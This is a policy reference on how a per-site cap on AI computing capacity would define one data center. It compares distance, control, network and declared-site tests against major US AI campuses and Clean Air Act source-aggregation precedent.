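# What counts as one AI data center under a per-site compute cap

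## Why a per-site compute cap needs a definition of a site

A per-site compute cap is a legal limit on the AI computing capacity that one facility may hold, whatever its owner holds elsewhere. That capacity comes from specialized chips, mostly graphics processors, which companies install in data centers by the tens or hundreds of thousands to train and run AI models. People who want governments to slow or supervise AI development often start with the chips because they are physical. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) rates large clusters of chips as easier to monitor than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and share.

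Most published proposals limit something other than a site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and found numerical thresholds in four. All four cap the computation that may go into training a single model, at totals between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP (a FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic). One of the four, physicist Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, published by Keep the Future Human, proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP on the computation behind any model's output and a second ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the rate at which a model may run. Both limits apply to the model wherever it is, regardless of the size of the building.

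A per-site cap limits how fast one place can compute but not for how long, so a lawful site that runs long enough will pass any given amount of training compute. A cap on a country's total stock of compute is coarser still. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post, suggests that the United States and China negotiate a limit on the gigawatts of additional data centers. A country under that limit could still put all of that capacity in a single county.

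*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes something close to a per-site cap. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to work on AI far beyond human ability. Under the draft agreement, member states would gather their AI chips into declared, monitored data centers, and any one unmonitored facility could hold no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. Sixteen chips is a tiny number beside a modern campus, but applying the rule still requires deciding whether two rooms with 16 chips each are one facility or two.

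Researchers who work on verifying such agreements use "data center" in different ways. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) treats a data center as a physical space that houses compute, with some actor responsible for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) calls a cluster or data center "large-scale" when it has the power of thousands of high-end chips, even if those chips sit in many locations. Each usage suits its report, but if a statute counts capacity per data center, the difference could decide whether a company is breaking the law.

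### Two units, and why the number format matters

AI computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the capacity of a site's actual chips. The conversion is difficult because chips process shorter numbers faster. The H100, for example, is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for a public database of large AI data centers, uses the H100's 8-bit speed to convert a site's compute into H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing the site's peak operations per second by 1.979 × 10¹⁵. *Article II* of MIRI's proposed treaty, posted on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the 16-bit speed and sets one H100e at 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about half of Epoch's figure.

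If every chip ran twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, as the H100 does, the choice of conversion wouldn't matter, because the site's total and the divisor would halve together. Suppose a manufacturer sells a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and runs no faster on shorter ones. Epoch's conversion makes it 0.51 H100e and MIRI's makes it 1.01, so a campus with 800,000 of these chips holds either 404,000 or 808,000 H100e. Under a cap of 500,000 H100e, the campus is lawful by Epoch's conversion and far over the limit by MIRI's. A cap written in raw operations per second is also ambiguous unless it specifies the number length, since 10²¹ operations per second is about 505,000 H100s at 8 bits and about 1.01 million at 16.

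The MIRI draft shows how easy it is to confuse 8-bit and 16-bit figures. According to the notes to *Article V* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 16 H100s, busy half the time, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit arithmetic. A reader who used the 16-bit speed from the definition of H100e would get about 15 days and four years. The draft uses the 8-bit speed because it counts training operations in whichever format gives the higher total. Any law that sets a compute threshold has to name the format next to the number.

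The other common unit is IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone, without cooling and other overhead. To estimate the power of the entire facility, Epoch multiplies IT power by a default ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. A campus with 500 megawatts of IT power would need about 600 or 700 megawatts in total. If a cap's wording doesn't specify which measure applies, reading it as a limit on IT power could allow up to 40 percent more computing equipment than reading it as a limit on total power.

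Outsiders can estimate a site's power more easily than its chip count, using the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, but the estimates are rough. Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a campus it puts at 400 megawatts could easily have 300 or 550. A site's power also doesn't determine its compute, because some chips do more computation per watt. By Epoch's figures, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than Oracle's in Abilene, Texas, but about a fifth less computing capacity.

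### The splitting problem

In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis at 1,112,000 H100e. Under an illustrative cap of 500,000 H100e per site, at 8-bit precision, the campus is at more than twice the limit if it counts as one site. If the same chips count as three equal sites, each has about 371,000 H100e, so all three are lawful and each could add another 129,000. Epoch has since raised its estimate to 1,475,000 H100e, and three equal sites would still be just under the cap, at about 492,000 each.

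A per-site cap of C lets a developer with n sites use up to n × C compute in total. The law would set C, but n depends on where one site ends and the next begins. If the developer can choose n, the cap doesn't limit its total compute. Developers have less reason to split a site when splitting is expensive. A fence or a second lease costs almost nothing next to a campus worth tens of billions of dollars, while a second location with its own land and grid connection costs a great deal. A boundary rule that requires real separation makes the developer pay for that second location.

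As data centers grow, a fixed cap gives operators more reason to split one campus into several sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest data center by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest campus would have to count as twice as many sites every seven months to comply with the cap.

The definition of a site can also be too broad. A rule that counted everything under one owner as a single site would put a company with 300,000 H100e in Indiana and 300,000 in Mississippi over the limit, although neither location is near it. Such a rule would be a cap on companies, and its supporters ought to defend it as one.

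This reference compares four boundary tests:

- Under a distance test, buildings count as one site when they stand on adjoining land or within a set distance of each other.
- Under a control test, they count as one when the same person or company can direct what happens in them.
- Under a network test, they count as one when dedicated high-capacity fiber lets their chips work on the same computation.
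- Under a declared-site test, a government draws the boundary and reports it to an international inspectorate, which may question it.

### What the cap is for

The right test depends on the cap's purpose. The proposals cited here do not pair purposes with site boundaries, so the pairings below are inferences from how each kind of harm arises.

One purpose of a per-site cap is to limit the largest single training run. Epoch AI connects the growth of single sites with more capable models, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100e within two years if trends held. Under a cap of 500,000 H100e, that run would need five full sites. If fast enough fiber connects the five and the law counts them separately, the run can still go ahead, and the cap changes only where the chips are located. This purpose therefore favors the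 network test. The test would also count neighboring facilities separately if they are not connected. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that users can partition a facility. Two adjacent halls with no connection between them cannot combine their chips for a larger run. Aguirre describes a way to cap the cluster directly, without reference to buildings, by giving each chip a hardware-enforced list of the other chips it may connect to.

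A cap might instead serve to lengthen the time a treaty violator needs to reach a given number of operations. That time is the number of operations divided by the chips' combined speed and the share of time they are busy. If the chips are busy half the time, as the MIRI notes assume, a full site of 500,000 H100e reaches Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ operations in about 23 days, and a site of 100,000 takes about 117. These figures hold only if the violator uses one site, but a government breaking a treaty can command every site on its territory, whoever owns the buildings. The boundary of a site therefore has to depend on who can command the chips, which is the control test, and it should include chips the violator could connect within weeks as well as those already connected. A per-site cap delays a determined state very little unless joining the sites is slow.

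Inspectors have an interest that pulls against a low cap, because they want few sites and visible ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report a worldwide stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Treating each as one H100e, which is crude, gives the fewest sites that could hold them all:

| Cap per site (H100e, 8-bit) | Fewest sites for 20.2 million H100e | Time for one full site to perform 10²⁷ operations at half use |
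|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 21 | 12 days |
| 500,000 | 41 | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 202 | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 2,020 | 3.2 years |

Each step down the table adds delay but requires inspectors to make more trips. The bottom row is also close to the smallest site they could find unaided. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e. In a small test they cite, an image classifier found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling plant looks like a hotel's, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

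If the cap is meant to make inspection easier, the natural boundary is the declared site, drawn widely enough that one team can enter through one gate and inspect everything inside, regardless of who owns each hall. But easier inspection is little reason to cap large sites. MIRI's draft is consistent with this, since it puts the tight limit on unmonitored facilities and favors keeping the other chips in fewer places.

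The purpose with the most political support at present is to protect communities that object to the power lines, water use and noise of data centers. CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers* reports that in September New York's governor advised local governments to seek at least $1 million per megawatt from developers, some months after the state had imposed a moratorium on large new data centers. MeriTalk's *Rep. Ro Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* describes a House resolution that calls for a ban on data centers within 2,500 feet of homes and schools. Neither measure caps computing capacity, but a cap with the same motive would favor the distance test, since two unrelated companies on adjoining plots can strain a substation just as one company would. It would also favor a different unit, such as New York's megawatts of utility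 demand, which include cooling. At Epoch's ratio of 1.4, a campus with 500 megawatts of IT power has 700 megawatts of utility demand, so counting utility demand instead of IT power adds $200 million under New York's formula.

A data center rule can satisfy the neighbors without limiting AI training runs. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centers because, they argue, it does not directly address the risks from AI and leaves open the possibility of building dangerous systems.

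### Four disputed cases

Most sites will raise no dispute. An isolated building with one owner and no special link to anywhere else is one site under all four tests. The tests give different results in four situations, and large AI developments tend to involve several of them at once.

Adjacent buildings are the clearest example of why the definition matters. Two buildings with 300,000 H100e each might stand a few hundred meters apart on separate parcels, with separate owners and no shared network. They would be one site, and over the cap, under a distance test, but two sites under a test based on control or network links.

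Data centers come online in stages over months or years, according to Epoch. A developer could open a data center with 300,000 H100e, apply two years later to build 300,000 more next door, and describe the second phase as a new project. None of the four tests settles this case, because they define what belongs together but not when to apply the definition. A regulator who looked only at the new application would find that it complied with the cap.

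Even a single building can be hard to classify. A landlord might supply power and cooling to two halls in which different companies own the chips. Whether the building counts as one site or two under the control test depends on which kind of control matters, because the landlord can switch everything off but only the chip owners decide what the chips compute. Regulators would also struggle to learn the facts. Epoch says that it sometimes cannot tell who uses a given data center or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are often secret.

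Sites joined by fiber are the reverse of the first case. For example, one company might train a single model across two campuses hundreds of kilometers apart, each with 400,000 H100e. Under a distance test, these are two lawful sites, but under a network test they are one site with 800,000 H100e. Baker and colleagues would count the chips together regardless of location, while Scher and Thiergart's definition, based on physical space, would count each campus separately.

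## How the largest AI campuses are laid out and owned

Four current developments contain all of these disputed cases. SpaceXAI runs three data centers around Memphis, two of them on opposite sides of a state line. In Abilene, Texas, several companies share a campus that serves OpenAI under Stargate, the $500 billion venture OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. Meta has spread its Prometheus cluster along a business park in New Albany, Ohio. Microsoft has connected two sites named Fairwater, one in Wisconsin and one in Georgia, with fiber.

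"Owner" is too vague for any of these campuses because five roles are involved. The landowner holds title to the ground. The building developer builds or converts the shell, the building before the computers go in, and often leases it to someone else. The chip owner has bought the computing hardware. The operator runs the facility day to day, including its power and cooling, and the user decides what the chips compute. One company may fill all five roles at a site, or nearly every role may belong to a different company.

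Public information about these roles is incomplete. Epoch AI's database of 96 large AI data centers lists a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, with some entries marked as likely or speculative. It has no field for the landowner or the operator, so finding those requires searching property records, court papers and the trade press.

Epoch's capacity figures for the four developments in November 2026, with H100e at 8-bit precision, were:

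| Data center | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | H100e | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 1 | 340 | 276,000 | November 2025 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | June 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | 8 | 824 | 1,019,000 | November 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus, New Albany | 18 | 676 | 770,000 | November 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 4 | 636 | 769,000 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 1 | 369 | 446,000 | April 2026 |

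Epoch AI has since raised its power figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which corresponds to the newer estimate of 1,475,000 H100e. The Prometheus row includes eight buildings that Epoch expected to open by 30 November.

The number of buildings is a poor guide to a campus's capacity. Colossus 2 averages 556,000 H100 equivalents per building and Prometheus about 43,000, because Colossus 2 uses enormous industrial buildings while most of the Prometheus buildings are tents. A cap that treated every building as a separate site would block Colossus 2 but barely restrict Prometheus.

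### Memphis and Southaven

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a closed Electrolux factory at 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road in southwest Memphis into its first large data center, Colossus 1. Colossus 2 followed on Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven district. Colossus 3 occupies a former warehouse at 2400 Stateline Road West in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act*, sent to xAI in February 2026, still describes Colossus 3 as planned. According to Measured AI's profile *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, it began running in the first quarter of 2026 and holds about 200,000 chips. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, and Epoch now lists the business as SpaceXAI.

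Colossus 2 and Colossus 3 are a few hundred feet apart, on opposite sides of a road and the state line. Colossus 1 is just over 8 miles (13 kilometers) from both, outside the 10 kilometers that Epoch AI uses as a rule of thumb for one data center. Colossus 2 and Colossus 3 get power from a gas-fired plant at 2875 Stanton Road South in Southaven, 0.9 miles (1.4 kilometers) from Colossus 3. Only Colossus 1 takes power from the public grid, as Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* also reports.

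Sources also differ on the campuses' street addresses. The NAACP's letter gives Colossus 2 as both 5400 and 5420 Tulane Road. Measured AI lists three parcels for it: the main building and its cooling plants at 5420, a second large metal building and batteries at 5414, and a substation at 5408. An online list, *Every data center we're tracking*, puts Colossus 1 at 3231 Riverport Road. A government that registered sites by street address could count Colossus 1 twice or Colossus 2 as three sites.

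Colossus 1 also has three different acreage figures, each a reasonable measure of its size. Measured AI puts it on an 81-acre site, but SpaceX's purchase of the building included two parcels totaling 217 acres. Epoch AI traced the site on satellite images and got 0.39 square kilometers, or about 96 acres. It followed the edge of the cleared land rather than the property lines, and included the substations next door but not power plants farther away.

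The published capacity of Colossus 2 depends on which buildings it includes, and that isn't clear. Epoch AI numbers three buildings there but doesn't give their addresses. Colossus 3, a Southaven warehouse that has stood since 2001, was running by spring, while Epoch's Building 3 had only half a roof in June. Colossus 3 must therefore be either Epoch's Building 2 or outside Epoch's total. Measured AI puts Colossus 3 at about 250 megawatts. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, that would support close to 300,000 H100e, more than all of Colossus 1.

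Two wholly owned xAI subsidiaries hold the property on either side of the state line. CTC Property LLC bought the three Tulane Road parcels for $79.9 million in February 2025 and operates both Tennessee data centers. MZX Tech LLC owns Colossus 3 and the gas plant, so the two data centers that face each other across the road have different owners on their deeds. Stateline Power LLC owns turbines at the plant and rents them to xAI. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which supplies power equipment, owns 50.1 percent of Stateline, and xAI owns the other 49.9 percent.

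Epoch lists SpaceXAI as the chip owner at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. However, Measured AI reports that Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board, raised a $5.4 billion fund to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. SpaceX records its deals with Valor as loans and the chips as its own assets, against about $9 billion of debt at the end of March. The fund may hold legal title to chips that SpaceX carries on its books, so a cap that assigned chips to their owner would have to specify whether that meant the holder of legal title or the company that records them as assets.

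The users are mostly other companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. At Colossus 2, Epoch lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI itself and Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that SpaceX agreed in June to buy. Measured AI adds Reflection AI, a startup that pays $150 million a month for chips at Colossus 2. Citing a Justice Department filing, it also reports that the US military runs classified work at Colossus 2 and 3. Google has contracted for about 110,000 chips from October. Anthropic's contract covers roughly 325,000 chips split between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, so a distance rule might well divide one customer's chips between two data centers.

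### Abilene

The Stargate campus at 5502 Spinks Road is far more regular, with eight buildings of similar design, each with 103 megawatts of IT power and about 127,000 H100e. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first opened in September 2025 and the second in December. Two more followed in May 2026, another two by September, and the last two around the start of November. The campus would have exceeded the illustrative cap of 500,000 H100e in May, when the third and fourth buildings brought it to 509,000.

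The November date is an estimate that Epoch projected from the pace of an earlier building, because Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings on its September earnings call. Disclosed facts also take time to reach the public record. Oracle announced on 10 September that six buildings were ready for the customer, but Epoch's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, shows the campus's total rising to match only on 28 October, almost seven weeks after the announcement. Four days later, the estimated opening of the last two buildings raised the total again, to twice its level a week earlier.

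Developers cleared land for the two northern buildings first. An older 200-megawatt substation had enough capacity for that pair, and a separate 1-gigawatt substation came later. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) reports that the developer obtained air permits for the campus's 360-megawatt gas plant in stages, a practice that a former federal enforcement chief has criticized. Floodlight puts the campus at 1,100 acres and Epoch puts it at 875, of which the eight buildings cover about a tenth. Someone who saw only the first two buildings and their substation in 2025 could have taken them for a complete data center of 255,000 H100e, well under the cap.

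Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists OpenAI, Oracle, Lancium, Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure as partners in the project but doesn't give their roles. Lancium, a Texas company that prepares large sites with grid connections for computing, probably holds the land. Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI, developed the buildings, and Blue Owl and Primary Digital are investors. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch notes that Oracle does not operate the facility, so the operator is most likely Crusoe, which also answered Floodlight's questions about how the gas turbines would run.

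All eight buildings have the same chip owner and user, but the next buildings on the adjacent land will not share them. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of total power but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported in April that Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe for the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a public list of AI data centers, describes the deal as a lease of the six buildings that OpenAI and Oracle had given up, with 700 megawatts of capacity. Epoch's figure is about 1.3 times Lockwood's, which would make sense if Epoch's included cooling and Lockwood's covered only IT power, but neither Epoch nor Lockwood confirms this.

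A second neighbor, Vantage, another data center developer, is building a 1,200-acre campus just across the county line in Shackelford County. It will have ten buildings and a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, which Epoch converts to 4.2 million H100e. The campus is also a Stargate site, so Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

Of the two neighboring sites, Microsoft's has the same developer as the eight Stargate buildings but a different user, and Vantage's has the same chip owner and user but a different developer. A regulator who grouped buildings by developer would count Microsoft's computers with OpenAI's and leave out the Vantage campus. Grouping by user would put OpenAI's two campuses together, at more than 5 million H100e, and count Microsoft's buildings separately.

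### New Albany

Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* counts 27 buildings, finished or planned, along the full length of the New Albany Business Park. Eighteen are weatherproof tents, which Meta can put up in months. The rest are conventional data centers, some of which belong to landlords. QTS, a data center company that Blackstone owns, owns one, and Vantage is building three more. Epoch still counts all 27 as one data center because Meta owns the chips inside them.

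Six of the buildings were running in January, with a total of 419,000 H100e. Four tents raised the total to 536,000 by the end of August, and Epoch expects 1,164,000 when the last tents open in 2028. The three Vantage buildings should hold about 73,000 H100e each once they open in 2027. If a rule assigned rented buildings to the landlord, those 219,000 H100e would no longer count toward Meta's total, and neither would the compute in the QTS building.

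Each group of six tents depends on its own gas plant. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, names the Williams Companies, not Meta, as the developer and operator of the first two plants, Socrates South and Socrates North. A developer could therefore argue that each plant and its tents make up a separate facility. Each of the three facilities would then hold about 175,000 H100e, far below the illustrative cap.

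The arrangement also lets outsiders work out which tents are running. Infrared drone footage from 31 August showed bright roof vents on four of the six tents in the southern group. Turbines with about 69 percent of the power plant's capacity were operating at the time, close to the two-thirds expected if only those four tents were drawing power. Epoch used both observations to date the opening of the four tents.

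The cluster probably extends beyond the 27 buildings. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reports that Meta also rents capacity from landlords and cloud companies elsewhere in the region and connects it to Prometheus through its own network. Meta also has land for expansion. It has been in New Albany since 2017, on a tract that Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* puts at 740 acres, and Measured AI finds another 801 undeveloped acres in Meta's name across central Ohio. The largest of these holdings, 373 acres, is in Johnstown. A campus there would be in a different town, possibly connected to the New Albany campus by fiber, and every boundary test would have to cover that case.

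Google's data center at 1101 Beech Road is across the street from Meta's, according to *Data Centers 2026* (2026), a survey of the largest campuses by the industry newsletter Data Center Richness. The two companies are competitors with separate chips, but a strict distance test could count their sites as one, so either company could use up the limit for both.

Data Center Richness also describes how SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts the same area. SemiAnalysis ranks groups of campuses connected by high-speed networks, so it treats Google's several sites around Columbus as one cluster with more than a gigawatt of capacity, about half of it for AI. Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they are close together and share a chip owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. This is partly why the two rankings of the world's largest sites differ. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle,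 which Epoch listed as the first to reach a gigawatt, is fourth on the SemiAnalysis list.

### Fairwater in Wisconsin and Georgia

Microsoft's Wisconsin site is in Mount Pleasant, south of Milwaukee. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists one running building, which opened in April with 446,000 H100e, and expects a second in early 2027. Microsoft replaced its original design for a separate area to the northwest with a plan for nine more buildings, and crews were grading the ground for them in May. Epoch projects that by 2028 the site will have 11 buildings, 2,263 megawatts and 4,528,000 H100e, the largest planned capacity in its database. The nine buildings would roughly triple the site's power but multiply its computing capacity by five, because Epoch assumes they will hold more efficient chips.

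Other sources divide Mount Pleasant differently. Data Center Map's *Microsoft Fairwater 1 Campus* lists ten buildings as one campus, nine on Durand Avenue and one at 90th Street. Baxtel, a data center directory, describes a first phase of three buildings on 315 acres, permission to expand by 1,000 acres, and approval in January for 15 more buildings, for a total of 18. Lockwood's *Mount Pleasant* treats Microsoft's parcels there as separate projects and says the company has bought 1,900 acres in the area. Because Microsoft appears to fill every role except perhaps that of user, a control test would count all of these parcels as one site. Under a distance test, the answer could depend on who owns the land between them.

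The Georgia site, which Microsoft calls Atlanta, is in the suburb of Fayetteville, where Microsoft is a tenant of QTS. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* describes four buildings that QTS built and Microsoft fills with its own chips. The first two opened in October 2025 and the others in June 2026. QTS does not disclose its customers, and the county development authority that helped recruit it declined to comment, so the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) relied on an open records request to identify the landlord. The records showed only one suitable site in Fayetteville with permission for data center occupancy, and it was inside a 615-acre QTS campus.

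Two more shells were under construction on that campus in May, and Epoch does not know whether Microsoft is their tenant. If Microsoft is the tenant and equips them like the first four, the campus would go from 769,000 H100e to about 1.15 million. If the tenant is another company, QTS will have two unrelated customers on one property.

Epoch lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users of both Fairwater sites. This is a judgment about who the customers are, because Microsoft sells computing as a cloud service and can move a customer's work among its data centers.

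Microsoft connects the two sites, which are more than 1,000 kilometers apart, through a network it calls the AI WAN (wide-area network). Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes it as a dedicated optical network with predictable, low delays over long distances, intended to let separate sites work as one supercomputer. According to Converge Digest, the network also reaches Microsoft's older AI supercomputers, and the company added more than 120,000 fiber miles across the United States in one year to extend it. (Fiber miles count every strand in a cable, so the routes are much shorter.) Together the two Fairwater sites have 1,215,000 H100e, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in Epoch's November figures.

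Microsoft uses units both smaller and larger than a campus. In June its president, Brad Smith, called the Wisconsin data center "fully operational" when Epoch counted one of eleven planned buildings. The company calls the linked sites an AI "superfactory", which covers buildings in at least two states.

### Who fills each role

Where the public record leaves a role open, the table gives the likeliest holder and marks it as probable.

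| Place | Landowner | Building developer | Chip owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | xAI | SpaceXAI | CTC Property (xAI) | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | CTC Property (xAI) | xAI | SpaceXAI, with some chips under Valor leases | CTC Property (xAI) | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI, Reflection AI, US military |
| Colossus 3 | MZX Tech (xAI) | xAI | SpaceXAI, probably | MZX Tech (xAI), probably | SpaceXAI, US military |
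| Abilene, eight Stargate buildings | Lancium, probably | Crusoe | Oracle | Crusoe, probably | OpenAI |
| Abilene, adjacent site | Unclear | Crusoe | Microsoft, probably | Crusoe, probably | Microsoft, probably |
| Prometheus, Meta's own buildings | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta | Meta |
| Prometheus, rented buildings | QTS or Vantage | QTS or Vantage | Meta | QTS or Vantage, probably | Meta |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft, probably |
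| Fairwater Atlanta | QTS | QTS | Microsoft | Unclear | OpenAI and Microsoft, probably |

Meta's own buildings are the only ones where one company clearly fills all five roles. Some landlords also have different tenants at different sites. QTS houses Meta's chips in Ohio and Microsoft's in Georgia, and Vantage is building for Meta in New Albany and for Oracle in Shackelford County.

The roles can also change much faster than anyone can put up a building. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built to train its own Grok models. On 23 May SpaceX bought the building and land from Phoenix Investors, its landlord since 2024. Epoch compared satellite images from February and June, before and after both changes, and found no major difference in the site except some solar panels next to the building. After the first three months, either side can end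 Anthropic's contract on 90 days' notice.

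## Drawing the line by distance and property

A regulator can apply a distance test with little more than a map, without knowing who owns the chips or what they compute.

A distance rule is appealing mostly because it is easy to apply. Anyone can buy a satellite image and measure the gap between two buildings. The result stays the same when owners and users change, as both did at Colossus 1 in May 2026. Developers can check the rule before they buy land and commit billions of dollars, and they can get around it only by building somewhere else.

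### The Clean Air Act's three-part test

American air law has drawn lines like this since 1980. A company that plans a large source of pollution needs a stricter permit than one that plans a small source, so companies gain when regulators count one plant as several. The law doesn't cover computing capacity, so its lessons apply to a compute cap only by analogy. Companies would probably be more tempted to split sites under a compute cap, because reaching the cap would force them to stop adding chips, while crossing an emissions threshold means installing better pollution controls.

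The yearly emissions at which the stricter rules begin are the major-source threshold. It is commonly 100 tons of a pollutant for an operating permit, known as a Title V permit, and 250 tons for a construction permit in areas that meet air quality standards. Regulators may add several activities together, a step called source aggregation, only when the activities meet three conditions. Anne Idsal (2019), in *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations*, quoted them from the regulation when she was acting head of the air office at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The activities must:

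- "belong to the same industrial grouping", meaning that they share the first two digits of a government industry code
- be "located on one or more contiguous or adjacent properties"
- be "under the control of the same person (or persons under common control)"

Activities that fail any one condition are separate sources. EPA wrote the test after a federal appeals court ruled on its earlier definition in 1979, and wanted it to approximate what the agency called the "common sense notion of a plant". EPA considered also requiring that the activities depend on each other to function, but dropped the idea because checking would have "embroiled the agency in numerous, fine-grained analyses". It used the industry code as a simpler substitute. EPA declined to set a maximum distance between activities, although it did not intend to treat activities many miles apart along a pipeline as one source.

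Under a compute cap, the industry code would do little to separate one site from another, since nearly all AI data centers are in the same business. The cap would have to rely on location and control.

### The dispute over "adjacent"

Contiguous properties touch. Adjacent properties can be near each other without touching, and the regulation doesn't specify how near. EPA's staff decided case by case, and they soon brought back the idea that the agency had rejected, asking whether the facilities depended on each other. The Sixth Circuit's *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012), the appeals court decision that rejected this practice, lists several of their letters:

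| Year | Facilities | Miles apart | Connection | EPA's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Two facilities that could not produce independently | 1.8 | Pipeline | One source |
| 1981 | Two General Motors operations | 1 | Dedicated railroad | One source |
| 1996 | Brewery and the landfarm serving it | 6 | Landfarm integral to the brewery | One source |
| 1997 | Pump station and production operations in Utah | 21.5 | Channel carrying raw materials | One source |
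| 1998 | Parts of an Illinois steel mill | 3.7 | Interdependent, historically one source | One source |
| 1999 | Mine and plant in Colorado | 35–40 | Pipeline | Distance alone did not rule out one source |
| 1999 | Two bulk gas terminals | 0.9 | None | Separate |
| 2010 | Facilities in Minnesota | 3 | Daily transport of materials | One source |

Two gas terminals less than a mile apart were counted as separate sources, while a pump station was counted as part of the same source as the operations it served, which were across a lake and more than 21 miles away. A company could not have predicted either result from the sites' locations alone.

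Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulfide from the gas produced by about 100 wells. The wells were spread over 43 square miles, between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant. Summit owned the pipelines but not the land in between. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons of the regulated pollutants a year, and adding the sulfur dioxide from any one well would have pushed it over the 100-ton threshold. The EPA decided that the plant and the wells were adjacent because they worked together to make a single product.

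The Sixth Circuit threw out that decision by two votes to one. EPA had argued that closeness depends on purpose, since a mile is a short distance to drive but a long way to throw a softball. The majority answered that the activities at two places don't change the distance between them. It also used EPA's 1980 warning against the agency, because the parties had spent nearly five years and at least 25 conference calls on the status of one gas plant. An oil industry group had told the court that almost every facility in its business connects to others by pipeline, so a test based on dependence had no obvious limit. The same concern applies to data centers, because fiber connects them across the country.

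Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented. She thought EPA had used the working relationship to help decide whether a given distance was short enough, not as a substitute for distance. She pointed out that EPA would not have asked Summit for maps if only the relationship mattered. Her reading is a fair defense of grouping the plant with the dozen or more wells within a mile of it, but it is harder to reconcile with EPA's letter about a mine 35 miles or more from its plant.

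EPA at first followed the ruling only in the Sixth Circuit's territory, which includes Tennessee, until the appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that the agency's own regulations required national consistency. EPA then settled the question for the oil and gas industry with a new rule, *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas* (2016). Under the rule, equipment on separate sites more than a quarter of a mile (400 meters) apart never counts as one source. Sites within a quarter mile of each other and under common control count as one source only if they share equipment for processing or storing oil or gas, such as tanks. Two wells that only feed the same pipeline stay separate.

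EPA had first proposed to count all equipment within a quarter mile as one plant. Several states that already used that distance replied that EPA had misunderstood their practice. They treated it as an outer limit and still decided whether the equipment inside it formed one plant. Other commenters proposed distances from 44 feet to a mile. EPA kept the quarter mile partly because oil companies commonly space their wells that distance apart.

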